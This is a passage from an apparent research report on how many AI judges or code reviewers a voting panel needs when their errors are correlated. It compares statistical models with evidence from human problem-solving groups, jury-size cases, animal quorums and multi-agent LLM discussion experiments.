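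Better ways of combining the votes also helped little. Weighting each model by its accuracy gave 72.2% on MNLI, and an established method that estimates every member's error rates without labels gave 70.7%. Across the four datasets, neither method closed more than 11% of the shortfall. Weights based on the measured correlations closed 21% of it on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority on AlphaNLI. Ten human labels per item, drawn from the same pool of annotators, had an effective number between 4.0 and 5.8, so the items themselves do not cause everyone to make the same mistakes.

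### The same correlation, different ceilings

The Kish formula describes the variance of an average. The reliability of a majority vote depends on how often more than half of the agents fail together, which pairwise correlation does not determine.

The common-vote model makes this easy to see. With probability ρ, all agents cast one common vote, which is right with probability p. Otherwise they vote independently, each with accuracy p. The correlation between any two agents is exactly ρ. In a very large group, the independent votes always produce the right majority, so the ceiling is

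ρp + (1 − ρ).

For p = 0.7 and ρ = 0.4, the ceiling is 0.28 + 0.60 = 0.88. The variance calculation instead gives 0.755, which is the chance that the average vote exceeds one half if it is normally distributed around 0.7 with variance ρp(1 − p) = 0.084.

In a third model, which is older in the literature on juries, each agent separately decides whether to copy an opinion leader, with probability π, or to use its own judgment. A mistaken explanation that many models met in their training data would have the same effect as a mistaken leader. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, shows that when the leader is as accurate as the agents, the correlation between two votes is ρ = π². A correlation of 0.4 therefore means that each agent copies the leader 63% of the time. If the leader and the agents are each 70% accurate, an agent is right only 26% of the time when the leader is wrong. The majority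 of a large group is then nearly always wrong when the leader is, which limits the group's accuracy to about 70%.

| Group size N | Independent errors | Common-vote model | Opinion-leader model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 75.0% | 72.6% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 82.1% | 71.5% |
| No limit | 100% | 88.0% | 70.0% |

In the opinion-leader model, nine agents do worse than three. If the leader's influence is weak, however, a large group outvotes even a mistaken leader, and its reliability approaches 100%. For p = 0.7, this happens when the correlation is below Karge's threshold of about 0.08, although at that correlation the Kish formula still caps the effective number of agents at about 12. The reviewer fooled by misleading programs has the same average accuracy of 0.7 but a correlation of 0.30, and the accuracy of its majority vote falls toward 50% as copies are added.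 The common-vote model would cap that group's accuracy at 91%.

The accuracy of measured panels seems closer to what the variance calculation predicts than to what the common-vote model predicts. Kohli's nine models had an average accuracy of 67.5% on MNLI. With that accuracy and a correlation of 0.391, a group of nine would reach 79% under the common-vote model, 69% under the opinion-leader model and 71% under the variance calculation. The panel's actual accuracy was 72.0%. The comparison is rough because the nine models differed in accuracy and the task had three labels.

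For copies of a single model, Yang, Hou and Yang used a version in which q varies across items according to a beta distribution with mean p and a spread set by ρ. It reproduced their juries' accuracy with a median error of 0.8 points on LLMBar and 0.4 points on a second benchmark, compared with 7.8 and 9.3 points for the independence formula. Because they estimated ρ from the same votes, this tests the model's shape more than its ability to forecast. With p = 0.7 and ρ = 0.4, the model's accuracy ceiling is 75%.

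*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* uses a bell-curve version. Each agent has a hidden score, part of which it shares with the others, and approves when the score falls below a cutoff. The correlation between hidden scores is larger than the correlation between errors. At an accuracy of 0.7, a hidden correlation of 0.61 corresponds to ρ = 0.4. Open-weight models from different families had average hidden correlations of 0.58 on good cases and 0.60 on bad ones, which fits well with Kohli's 0.39. If p is an agent's accuracy and r the hidden correlation, the error of an unlimited majority is

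Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √r),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At p = 0.8 and r = 0.6, this error is about 14%, compared with 20% for one agent. Across the range of correlations that the paper measured between families, an unlimited majority would keep between 21% and 90% of a single agent's errors.

At a given correlation, shared errors raise the chance of a unanimous mistake by a larger factor when each agent errs less often. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) tested three small models on true claims and on claims with a changed number or name, without a reference text to check against. The correlation between misses was similar for false numbers (0.402) and false names (0.368). But the models unanimously accepted false numbers 3.1 times as often as independent misses would predict, and false names 18.1 times as often. The common-vote model can produce this pattern: with ρ = 0.4, a unanimous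 miss is about 3 times as likely as it would be with independent misses if each agent misses 40% of false claims, and about 18 times as likely if each misses 15%.

Escalating only split votes to a stronger reviewer would not catch the panel's unanimous mistakes. Zhou and Lin check every claim that the majority accepts, once a labeled sample has shown that the models tend to miss the same errors. When the same three models received trusted reference texts, which is the best case, their unanimous mistakes disappeared. With references from a simple search tool, the panel still accepted fewer false claims but rejected more true ones.

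### When a larger panel helps

Two sets of experiments on small open-weight models seem to disagree. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested how well 16 models with at most 14 billion parameters could mark answers to mathematics, science and general-reasoning questions when given the correct answer. The researchers formed all ten possible juries of three from the five best models. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time and the best single model 89.55%. That gain of 0.06 percentage points is half the standard error, and it came from choosing the best of the ten juries after seeing their results. The jury also cost three times as much to run.

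Shin and Sala found that larger panels generally do better. They varied the panel from 2 to 20 agents on six tasks with two possible answers, and from 2 to 11 on six scoring tasks. From the smallest panel to the largest, their method gained 5.5 to 10 points of accuracy on every two-answer task and reduced the error on five of the six scoring tasks. On the sixth, a set of scores for research papers called Review-5K, the average error rose from 1.60 to 1.86.

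Part of the difference comes from the baselines the studies used. Laddha and colleagues compared their juries with the best individual, while Shin and Sala started from two models picked at random. On MNLI, Kohli's panel was only 0.2 points better than its best member but 4.5 points better than its average member. Kohli notes that an influential 2024 study by Verga and colleagues, which recommended panels of smaller models, compared them with the average member.

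Comparing a panel with its best member is fair only if the overseer knows which model is best. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best of Kohli's nine models on SNLI, but on MNLI it scored 68.3% and the panel scored 72.0%. An overseer who had chosen it for its SNLI result would have done better on MNLI with the panel. A vote can therefore protect against picking the wrong model, even when it does not improve on the best one.

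If the agents share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, a majority vote will reproduce it unless something corrects for it. Shin and Sala therefore calibrated the votes. They changed the formatting, length or order of answers while keeping the content the same, recorded how far each agent's score moved, and gave less weight to the agents and patterns that moved most. They tuned the method on labeled examples. Calibration helped large panels a great deal. On Chatbot Arena, where the right answer is the response that a person preferred, a plain majority of all twenty agents was right 51.7% of the time and the calibrated panel 64.6%. On HelpSteer3, another preference task, the figures were 49.0% and 61.0%.

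The tasks differed as well. The agents in *SLMJury* compared an answer with a known solution, and the top five were already accurate and made largely the same mistakes. Shin and Sala's agents predicted human preferences and quality scores. Each agent was weak at this, which left more room for different errors to cancel. No experiment has varied the comparison, the calibration and the task separately, so how much each contributes is unknown. The most useful evidence for a company choosing code reviewers would be a test of its own candidates, including the best single reviewer, on its own past programs.

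### Correlations that differ between good and bad programs

The sections above used one ρ for every item, but agents' misses may be more correlated than their false alarms, or less. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* treats the two correlations separately and shows that a difference between them can change the best quorum.

The table gives the quorum with the lowest total cost for the nine reviewers from the previous section, who each catch 40% of bad programs and reject 5% of good ones. It assumes that half of all programs are bad and that the common-vote model describes the correlated errors.

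| Where errors are correlated (ρ = 0.4) | Best quorum if a miss costs 4 false alarms | Best quorum if a miss costs 6 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 2 | 1 |
| On bad programs only | 2 | 2 |
| On good programs only | 1 | 1 |

Correlated misses make a quorum of one less attractive. When all nine reviewers overlook the same flaw, no quorum can catch it, so lowering the quorum to one catches few additional bad programs and still produces many false alarms. Correlated false alarms make a quorum of one more attractive, because they fall on the same good programs instead of spreading across many, so fewer good programs are flagged when one objection is enough.

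When reviewers' misses are correlated, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence that a program is good than a divided vote. For the nine reviewers in the second row of the table, unanimous approval is 2.6 times as likely for a good program as for a bad one, while eight approvals and one objection are 8.2 times as likely. The single objection is a sign that the reviewers were voting independently, and eight independent approvals are strong evidence. The paper likewise concludes that unanimous approval can be a warning when correlation is stronger on bad cases.

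The effect was moderate in the paper's experiments. The paper estimated error rates and correlations on half of the items, chose quorums for committees of three to nine agents, and measured the loss on the other half. Majority voting had a loss of 60.25 on the paper's scale. Choosing the quorum from the error rates and the relative severity of misses and false alarms, as if errors were independent, reduced the loss to 52.50. Accounting for correlations reduced it to 50.77. The correlations changed the chosen quorum in 41% of cases, but more than four-fifths of the improvement came from replacing majority voting with the quorum that assumed independence. An overseer with limited time should first decide how to weigh misses against false alarms.

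### How many agents the human labels can support

All of these corrections require labeled cases. Kohli's estimate of the effective number of agents stabilized after about 200 to 300 of them. Rules that use the full pattern of votes need many more. Seven agents that each vote yes or no can produce 2⁷ = 128 patterns, and each additional agent doubles the number. To learn how often a program is bad when only agents 1, 4 and 6 object, an overseer must have seen that pattern before, preferably several times.

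Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, studied this trade-off with seven agents on four benchmarks. They compared a full table of vote patterns with simple rules such as averages and weighted votes, fitting each with 20 to 800 human labels. The simple rules had lower error in 16 of 20 comparisons, and in 11 of those the difference was clearly larger than the noise. With the full table, the number of agents that performed best on a separate validation set was usually well below seven. On LLMBar, it averaged 2.4 with 20 labels and 4.1 with 300. On Arena100K, a set of human preferences, it rose only from 2.4 with 50 labels to 2.7 with 400.

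The theoretical estimation error of the full table grows roughly as M log M / n, where n is the number of labels and M is the number of possible vote patterns. A weighted vote of N agents has an error bound of order √(N/n), which grows much more slowly as agents are added. The small optimum therefore applies to the full table and does not mean that averaging seven agents is worse than averaging three.

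A table can still justify the labels it needs when the pattern of the agents' answers matters more than the count. Zhu and colleagues built an artificial task in which the answer depended on a joint pattern across six agents. With 16 labels, 77% of the test items showed a pattern the table had never seen. With 512 or more labels, none did, and the procedure chose all six agents. The error eventually fell from 0.224 to 0.061. The four real benchmarks showed little sign of such patterns.

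Overseers also use labels to rank the candidate agents and to choose between the finished panels. Zhu and colleagues suggest using roughly a quarter of the labels for ranking, half for fitting and a quarter for the final choice. In separate tests, the same table-based procedure selected an average of 4.5 out of seven agents for safety, 2.2 for mathematics and 2.6 for code.

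## Minimum group sizes among people and animals

Three independent agents taking a majority vote already beat one, so voting needs no minimum group size to be useful. Experiments on people who work out an answer together do suggest a minimum, usually three, though the figure depends on which individuals the experimenters compare with the group.

### Real groups and nominal groups

Suppose a person working alone solves a certain puzzle 40% of the time. The chance that at least one of three such people solves it is 1 − 0.6³ = 78.4%. If real groups of three solve it 70% of the time, they do far better than the average person, but worse than three people working separately would do if someone could recognize a correct solution.

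Psychologists use nominal groups to separate the benefit of working together from the benefit of having more people. They take people who worked alone, sort them into sets of N, and score each set by its best member. They credit collaboration only if a real group of N beats that score. The score rises with N, and for the puzzle above it is 64% for two people, 78% for three and 92% for five.

Both comparisons yield a break-even size. They test whether a group outperforms a person picked at random or its own best member. The second comparison favors the individual, because the experimenters identify the best person only after scoring everyone. An overseer choosing among models such as Kohli's nine has to choose without those scores.

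### Pairs and threes

*Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (Laughlin, Hatch and colleagues, 2006) used a code-breaking task in which ten letters stand for ten numbers in a random order. On each trial, the solvers propose a sum in letters, such as A + D, and the experimenter gives the answer in letters. The solvers then guess the value of one letter and learn whether they are right. They try to work out the whole code in as few trials as possible.

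*Three-person groups best for problem-solving* (Jarrett, 2006) describes an experiment in which 760 students worked alone or in groups of two to five. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best of the same number of individuals working alone, and they proposed more complex sums. Pairs did no better than the best of two individuals. Groups of three, four and five did not differ from one another, so the researchers concluded that three people are necessary and sufficient to beat the best individuals on problems of this kind.

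Wiley and Jensen (2006), in *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two*, gave the same task to 90 students, who worked as 30 individuals, 15 pairs and 10 groups of three. The table shows the average number of trials needed to reach a solution, so lower is better.

| Group size N | Real groups | Best of N individuals | Average individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.87 | 8.87 | 9.67 |
| 3 | 6.7 | 8.5 | 9.67 |

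Pairs were 0.8 trials faster than the average individual but exactly as fast as the best of two. Groups of three were clearly faster than both. So the break-even size is three against the best member and perhaps two against the average one. The second figure is uncertain because Wiley and Jensen report a significant lead over individuals only for groups of three. Their scoring also compressed the differences among weak performers, because anyone who failed to finish within ten trials got a score of 11, and the average individual was already close to that limit.

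The third person seems to have made the groups more critical. Repeating a sum already tried, even in rearranged form, wastes a trial. Among individuals, 60% did this at least once, compared with 53% of pairs and 20% of groups of three, although this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Groups of three also chose more informative sums than the best of three individuals did. An earlier study from the same laboratory found that students working in pairs often accepted each other's statements passively. In a group of three, two people can disagree while the third has to weigh both sides.

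The members of the groups of three were no better at mathematics than the people who worked alone, so skill was not the explanation. But one member who could solve a short algebra problem was enough to improve a group of three, whereas a pair improved only when both members could solve it. This comparison is weak evidence because it includes only four groups of three and nine pairs.

All of these results come from one kind of task. A correct letter code is easy to demonstrate, and the experimenter confirmed or rejected a guess on every trial, so a member with a good idea could prove it to the others. A code reviewer can similarly prove a flaw by writing a test that exposes a password, but can't settle that way whether a design will cause trouble next year. These experiments don't show how many reviewers a company needs for the second kind of judgment. The groups in Wiley and Jensen's analysis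 were also made up of strangers. Laughlin and colleagues called for tests on other problem-solving tasks, and Jarrett notes that individuals may outperform groups at brainstorming.

### Six jurors or twelve

Courts have had to set a minimum size for juries, which have no answer key to check their verdicts against. In *Williams v. Florida* (1970), a man convicted of robbery by six jurors argued to the U.S. Supreme Court that the Constitution entitled him to twelve. The justices rejected his claim, by seven votes to one according to Sherman's *Supreme Court will decide whether criminal cases must have 12 jurors* (2026). They called the number twelve a historical accident. English juries had settled on it by some time in the fourteenth century, while earlier inquests in the Frankish empire had used 7 to 66 people.

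The justices then asked whether six people could do a jury's work, which includes deliberating, resisting outside pressure and representing the community. They concluded that six could, citing "experiments" that had found no discernible difference between the verdicts of juries of the two sizes.

Twelve scholars challenge that evidence in a brief they filed with the Court in August 2026. Calabresi, Diamond and colleagues (2026), in *Brief of Steven G. Calabresi*, went through the six publications the justices had cited:

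- a judge's impression of trials with five jurors
- a second-hand opinion that six jurors might deliberate as well as twelve
- the impressions of a court clerk and three lawyers in Massachusetts
- a summary of the Massachusetts article
- an announcement of a test that New Jersey was planning
- an article about saving money

None of them compared verdicts systematically.

The brief also argues that the justices misread research on dissent. They had assumed that one juror can hold out against five as well as two can against ten, because the proportions are equal. But in the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch had found that two dissenters resisted a majority of any size much better than one dissenter resisted a majority of three. Lone dissenters are more common on small juries. If each juror independently has a one-in-six chance of starting out with doubts, 62% of twelve-person juries will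 have at least two doubters, compared with 26% of six-person juries.

The brief supports the defendant in a pending case, and some of its signatories wrote the research it cites, so its overall verdict calls for some caution. Its sampling argument, however, can be checked by hand. If 10% of the population belongs to a minority, a randomly chosen jury of N includes at least one member of it with probability 1 − 0.9^N, which is 72% for twelve jurors and 47% for six. A study of 277 civil trials in Cook County, Illinois, found a similar gap, with no Black member on 2.1% of the twelve-person juries and 28.1% of the six-person juries.

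Michael Saks and Mollie Weighner Marti's 1997 meta-analysis pooled 17 studies covering 2,061 juries. In a brief, Calabresi and colleagues, including Saks, cite it and other research for the finding that juries of twelve deliberate longer and remember the evidence more accurately than smaller juries. The main advantage of smaller juries was that members shared the speaking time more evenly. Damages awards also vary more among small juries. The brief quotes an estimate that more than two-thirds of twelve-person juries would come close to the community's average award, compared with half of six-person juries. Sampling theory predicts roughly this difference, since halving a sample makes the spread of its average about 1.4 times as wide.

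These findings show that twelve jurors do several things better than six, but not how often either size reaches the right verdict, because researchers seldom know what the right verdict in a real trial was. They also don't identify a minimum size, a problem the U.S. Supreme Court faced in *Ballew v. Georgia* (1978), when it had to decide whether five jurors were enough. All the justices agreed that five were too few, but for different reasons. Justice Blackmun reviewed the new research at length, calling it "the only basis, besides judicial hunch" for such a decision, and admitted that it identified no bright line. Justice Powell wrote that "a line has to be drawn somewhere." As Calabresi and colleagues point out, most of the studies in Blackmun's opinion compared six jurors with twelve, so they were evidence against the six-person juries that the Court continued to allow.

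Justice White thought that a jury of five would not represent a fair cross-section of the community, although he had written the 1970 opinion that accepted six. The sampling formula gives little support for drawing the line between five and six. Going from six jurors to five lowers the chance of including a member of a 10% minority from 47% to 41%, while going from twelve to six lowers it by 25 percentage points. The Court chose six as the legal minimum, and no experiment has found that juries begin to work at that size.

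The U.S. Supreme Court may now abandon its 1970 rule allowing juries of fewer than twelve. *Kian v. Florida* (2026) concerns whether a person charged with a serious felony has a right to twelve jurors. Six states allow fewer. The defendant's lawyers rely mainly on what the word "jury" meant in 1791 and argue that later social science cannot change that meaning. According to *DOJ Says 12-Juror Rule Would Cause Unwarranted 'Upheaval'* (Lowrey, 2026), the U.S. Justice Department wants to keep the 1970 rule because overturning it could unsettle thousands of convictions. If the Court decides the case on historical grounds, the evidence on group size may play little part.

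### Quorums inside animal groups

Biologists also report critical numbers, but many of these are quorums. *Collective Movement in the Tibetan Macaques (Macaca thibetana)* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2015) describes how a troop of 32 monkeys in China, 12 of them adults, left its feeding site for the forest. When fewer than three adults set off within the first five minutes, the whole troop never followed. When three to six did, it followed between 40% and 85% of the time, and the rank and social ties of the early movers seemed to matter. It always followed when at least seven, a simple majority of the adults, set off in that time.

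Other species have quorums as well. White-faced capuchin monkeys are likely to move as a group once at least four of them head the same way. In the Japanese ant *Myrmecina nipponica*, the number of ants needed to settle on a new nest site rises with colony size, according to *The Social Relevance of Numbers* (Macchinizzi, Felisatti and Rugani, 2025).

A quorum is the number of members that must act before the group does, while a minimum group size is the number of members the group needs to do its job. The macaque study measured a quorum, finding that seven of the troop's twelve adults had to set off before the troop was certain to follow. A troop with six adults could never reach seven, but it might still travel well with a lower quorum. Finding a minimum size would require comparing troops of different sizes on the same decision. The study also recorded whether the monkeys moved together,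 which doesn't show whether they chose a good destination. Similarly, a company that rejects a program after two of nine reviewers object has set a quorum of two, but a panel of only two reviewers might do poorly.

Wolf packs offer something closer to a minimum group size. Macchinizzi and colleagues report that packs hunting bison usually have 9 to 13 members, and packs hunting elk 2 to 6. Bison are more dangerous, so hunting them takes more wolves. But these are typical sizes and do not show that eight wolves would fail to kill a bison. The extra wolves also add strength, so pack size is weak evidence of how many voters a judgment needs.

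*Collective Decision-Making in Homing Pigeons* tested flocks of 2, 5, 10 and 20 birds, releasing each size about ten times and recording how long the flock took to settle on a straight course. Flocks of every size tended to head toward home. Larger flocks did not choose better directions, but they took much longer to decide. The delay scaled with the number of pairs of birds that could interact, which is 1 in a flock of 2, 45 in a flock of 10 and 190 in a flock of 20.

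The number of animals making a decision may not change with the size of the group. In Princeton University's *Too many chefs* (2014), the biologist Iain Couzin observes that what matters is how many individuals decide, and a few fish may steer a large school.

### Why accuracy can peak at a small size

*Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes* (Kao and Couzin, 2014) gives a reason why a larger group may judge worse. Animals often rely on both independent and shared cues. A well-hidden predator is an independent cue, because each animal has its own chance of spotting it. A loud noise is a shared cue. Every animal hears the same sound, so a thousand animals have only one observation among them.

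Winklmayr, Kao and colleagues (2020), in *The wisdom of stalemates*, set out the model. The independent cue is right with probability r_I and the shared cue with probability r_C, both above 1/2. Each member follows its independent cue with probability w, and otherwise follows the shared cue. The group then takes a majority vote. If the shared cue is right, each member votes correctly with probability 1 − w + w × r_I. If the shared cue is wrong, that probability falls to w × r_I. The group's reliability is therefore

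R(N) = r_C × M(N, 1 − w + w × r_I) + (1 − r_C) × M(N, w × r_I),

where M(N, x) is the majority accuracy of N independent voters who are each right with probability x.

When w < 1/(2r_I), most members are expected to vote wrongly whenever the shared cue misleads them. A very large group then always follows the shared cue, and its reliability settles at r_C. The table uses r_I = 0.6, r_C = 0.7 and w = 0.7.

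| Group size N | Majority right when the shared cue is right | Majority right when the shared cue is wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.0% | 42.0% | 63.0% |
| 3 | 80.9% | 38.1% | 68.0% |
| 9 | 92.4% | 31.0% | 74.0% |
| 19 | 98.0% | 23.8% | 75.7% |
| 51 | 100.0% | 12.4% | 73.7% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 70.0% |

Reliability peaks at 19 members. Up to that size, adding members helps because the group becomes nearly certain to be right when the shared cue is right. Beyond it, adding members helps little in those cases and keeps reducing the group's chance of outvoting a misleading shared cue. The peak depends on how often members follow the independent cue. If they follow it half the time, reliability peaks at nine members. If they follow it 90% of the time, there is no peak, and reliability rises toward 100% as the group grows.

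The mathematics is close to that of the opinion-leader model of correlated errors, with the shared cue as the leader. For copies of an AI model, a misleading comment in a program could be the equivalent of the loud noise, since every copy reads it.

It is uncertain how common such peaks are in nature. According to the Max Planck Institute of Animal Behavior's *Collective Decision-Making*, the 2014 work found that larger groups do steadily better in only a minority of environments, and that a finite, often small, size is more often best. These environments are settings of a model, so their proportions may not match those of real habitats.

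The peak also depends on members continuing to follow the shared cue too often for the size of their group. In *Collective Learning and Optimal Consensus Decisions in Social Animal Groups* (Kao, Miller and colleagues, 2014), simulated animals learned how much to trust each cue from the results of their group's choices. They came to rely more on independent cues where this helped, and the group's accuracy came very close to the best possible, although no animal knew the size of its group. An overseer could look for a similar gain by giving reviewers different evidence, such as separate parts of a program's test results, before limiting their number.

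Another remedy is to let some groups end without a decision. Winklmayr and colleagues simulated groups of 3 to 200 animals in which each member repeatedly adopted the majority opinion of its neighbors. Some groups never reached a consensus, and this happened more often when the shared cue was wrong. In the example above, about 72% of members start with the right answer when the shared cue is right, and about 58% start with the wrong answer when it is wrong. The second majority is smaller, so a stalemate is more likely. Among groups that did reach a consensus, accuracy again rose with size.

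This remedy has a drawback, because the simulation measures accuracy only over the decisions that groups actually made. Stalemates do little harm to a fish that can stay in its shelter, and they would do little harm to a company that could pass undecided programs to a stronger reviewer. Stalemates also help less when members rarely use independent information. If w is 0.2, about 92% of initial votes are right when the shared cue is right and about 88% are wrong when it is wrong, so the vote isn't close in either case.

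Accuracy can also peak at a finite group size when agents share no cue. *Indecision and accuracy under social information across groups sizes* (Bate, Pilgrim and Mann, 2026) models agents that gather private evidence until they are confident enough to decide, while watching one another. An agent alone is right about 73% of the time, compared with 80% for the average agent in a group of 15 and about 87% in an unlimited group. Groups of more than roughly 200 do slightly better than an unlimited group, so the best size is finite.

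The cause is that the first decision comes sooner in larger groups, when the other agents have gathered less evidence and are more likely to be leaning toward the wrong choice. The first agent to decide is wrong 27% of the time, whatever the group's size, and agents whose own evidence favors the same choice follow it immediately. In the largest groups, just under half of the agents follow a wrong first decision. The rest notice how many did not follow and choose correctly.

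In this model, the majority's accuracy keeps rising with group size even after the average agent's accuracy has peaked, because the agents who follow a wrong decision stay just short of half. An overseer who counted every agent's final answer would therefore do best with the largest group available, while one who asked a single agent would do best with a smaller group.

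## Agents that discuss before they vote

The fish and pigeons in the previous section influence one another only through their actions, but AI agents can also read each other's reasons. Whether discussion makes a group more reliable depends on how often the right argument prevails and how much independence the agents lose.

### One round of discussion

After the agents have answered alone, a script gives each one a new prompt containing the question, its own previous answer and the other agents' answers, usually with a short explanation and a stated confidence. Each agent then keeps or changes its answer. The agents vote after two or three such rounds.

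A round can correct agents that were wrong, and it can talk agents that were right out of their answer. Let a be the probability that a wrong agent becomes right in one round, and b the probability that a right agent becomes wrong. If the agents' average accuracy is p before the round, it changes by

(1 − p) × a − p × b.

The first term is the gain from corrected agents and the second is the loss from misled ones. They cancel at

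p* = a / (a + b),

a threshold that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, derives. Suppose a is 0.3 and b is 0.1. Then p* is 75%. Agents that start at 60% climb to 66% after one round and 69.6% after two. Agents that start at 90% drop to 84% and then 80.4%. Members who start above 75% lose accuracy because few of them are wrong, so there is little left to correct and plenty to spoil.

N does not appear in the formula for the accuracy threshold p*, so an overseer cannot use the threshold to choose the number of agents. Groups of three and thirty agents with the same switching rates have the same p*. Group size affects the threshold only if it changes a or b.

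The derivation also assumes that a and b stay constant however many of the other agents are right. This is implausible, because a wrong agent should be easier to correct when nine others are right than when nine others share its mistake. In one of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own tests, an agent abandoned its wrong answer 4.4% of the time when all four of its peers shared that answer, and 63% of the time when the peers' messages came from unrelated questions.

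Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) measured both rates in *The Cost of Consensus*. They had groups of ten copies of a small open-weight model answer hard questions over three rounds, with each copy working alone in the first. The questions came from GSM-Hard, which has school word problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard, which has four-choice questions in subjects such as physics, logic and accounting. The table adds the threshold implied by their rates.

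| Benchmark and model | a | b | p* | One agent alone | Average member after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 18.8% | 6.9% | 73% | 25.6% | 56.1% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0% | 10.9% | 42% | 19.7% | 36.9% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 10.7% | 70.0% | 13% | 24.7% | 14.4% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 18.9% | 12.9% | 59% | 57.3% | 59.9% |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 15.8% | 21.4% | 42% | 46.0% | 43.8% |
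| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 17.7% | 14.8% | 54% | 53.7% | 59.0% |

In all six cases, members that started below the threshold improved and members that started above it got worse. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the rates come from the same conversations as the accuracies, and the three changes on MMLU-Hard are within the margins of error. The rates also changed during discussion, with Ministral's b on GSM-Hard rising from 55.5% to 70.0%. A 350-token limit on each reply may have caused some of that rise, since the same limit had made most of Ministral's answers on MMLU-Hard unreadable until the researchers raised it.

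Discussion can make a group less accurate even when it makes each member more accurate. If nine independent agents are each right 70% of the time, their majority verdict is right 90.1% of the time. If discussion raises each agent's accuracy to 75% but leaves all nine with the same answer, the majority verdict is right only 75% of the time.

### Discussion against a second look

Discussion gives an agent another chance to think about the question, which might help even if the agent read nobody else's answer. Experimenters separate this effect from the effect of reading other agents' answers with a control in which each agent revises its own answer alone for the same number of rounds. A second control, the noise placebo, gives each agent messages that other agents wrote about unrelated questions. *The Cost of Consensus* used both controls. The table shows how often the group's plurality vote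 was right.

| Benchmark and model | Discussion | Solo revision | Unrelated messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |

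Solo revision beat discussion in every row, although the two gaps for Llama could be due to chance. Qwen's accuracy on GSM-Hard rose from 25.6% for a single first answer to 58.8% after discussion, but agents that never saw each other's work did slightly better. The "noise" control is less clean than its name suggests because the unrelated messages were coherent solutions to other problems, and agents may have picked up useful arithmetic habits from them.

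The groups often started with the right answer and lost it during discussion. In 100 of Ministral's 300 attempts at GSM-Hard, solo revision succeeded and discussion failed. In 96 of those 100, at least one of the ten agents was right at the start, and in 56 a majority was.

Having each agent read fewer of the others did little to prevent this. Qwen agents on GSM-Hard adopted the previous round's most common answer 69.4% of the time when they read only two others, compared with 73.4% when they read all nine. Discussion did not beat solo revision at any level of contact. The study tested only groups of ten, so it cannot show whether groups of three would have lost less.

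### A scaling law for discussing groups

The Kish formula gives the effective number of agents when the correlation between any two of them is fixed. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, let the correlation depend on group size:

ρ(N) = c × N^(−β).

Here c sets the level of the correlation and β, the decay exponent, sets how fast it falls as the group grows. Putting this into the Kish formula gives

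effective number of agents = N / (1 + c × (N − 1) × N^(−β)).

The paper borrows its name from Maximilien Ringelmann, whose rope-pulling experiments, published in 1913, are the classic case of output per person falling as a group grows. Its curve has three regimes, which depend on β alone:

- If β is 0, the correlation never falls, and the effective number has a ceiling of 1/c.
- If β lies between 0 and 1, the effective number keeps growing, but only about as fast as N^β / c.
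- If β is 1 or more, the effective number grows in proportion to N.

With c at 0.5, the curve gives these effective numbers:

| Group size N | β = 0 | β = 0.25 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 6.9 |
| 30 | 1.9 | 4.2 | 20.2 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 66.9 |

Even in the middle column, where β is 0.25, a large group needs sixteen times as many agents to double its effective number.

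Bertalanič and Fortuna fitted the curve to groups of 2 to 30 agents. The agents answered each question alone in the first round, then answered again in two more rounds under discussion, solo revision or the noise placebo. In the discussion condition, each agent read every other agent's responses. The questions came from GSM-Hard, MMLU-Hard and GPQA, a set of four-choice, graduate-level science questions. The main runs used Qwen2.5-7B, and others used Llama, Ministral, a Qwen model four times as large, a reasoning model and groups of mixed models.

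They measured the effective number mainly by the variety of the answers, as 2^H, where H is the entropy of the group's answers in bits. Thirty agents that all agree have an effective number of 1, and thirty that split evenly between two answers have 2. A 27–3 split gives about 1.4. For thirty copies of Qwen2.5-7B, the results after the last round were:

| Benchmark | Discussion | Solo revision | Unrelated messages |
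|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard | 1.12 | 1.21 | 1.37 |
| GPQA | 1.15 | 1.29 | 1.76 |
| GSM-Hard | 1.79 | 6.10 | 6.44 |

The abstract reports that thirty agents in full contact produce no more answer diversity on MMLU-Hard than one. The figure of 1.12 supports this, but discussion did not cause the lack of diversity. The agents were copies of one model, and agreement between pairs was already 0.97 before any agent had read another's answer, on a scale where 1 means all answers match. After the discussion it was 0.94.

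On GSM-Hard, discussion reduced the variety of answers. Agreement rose from 0.51 to 0.78, and β fell from about 0.25 when agents had no contact to nearly 0 when they discussed, so slow growth with group size became a plateau. The lost variety was worth less than the table suggests, however, because a numerical answer can be wrong in many ways, and most of the six "agents" under solo revision were different wrong answers. The correlation between the thirty agents' errors was 0.91 after discussion and 0.69 after solo revision, or about 1.1 and 1.4 effective agents by the Kish formula.

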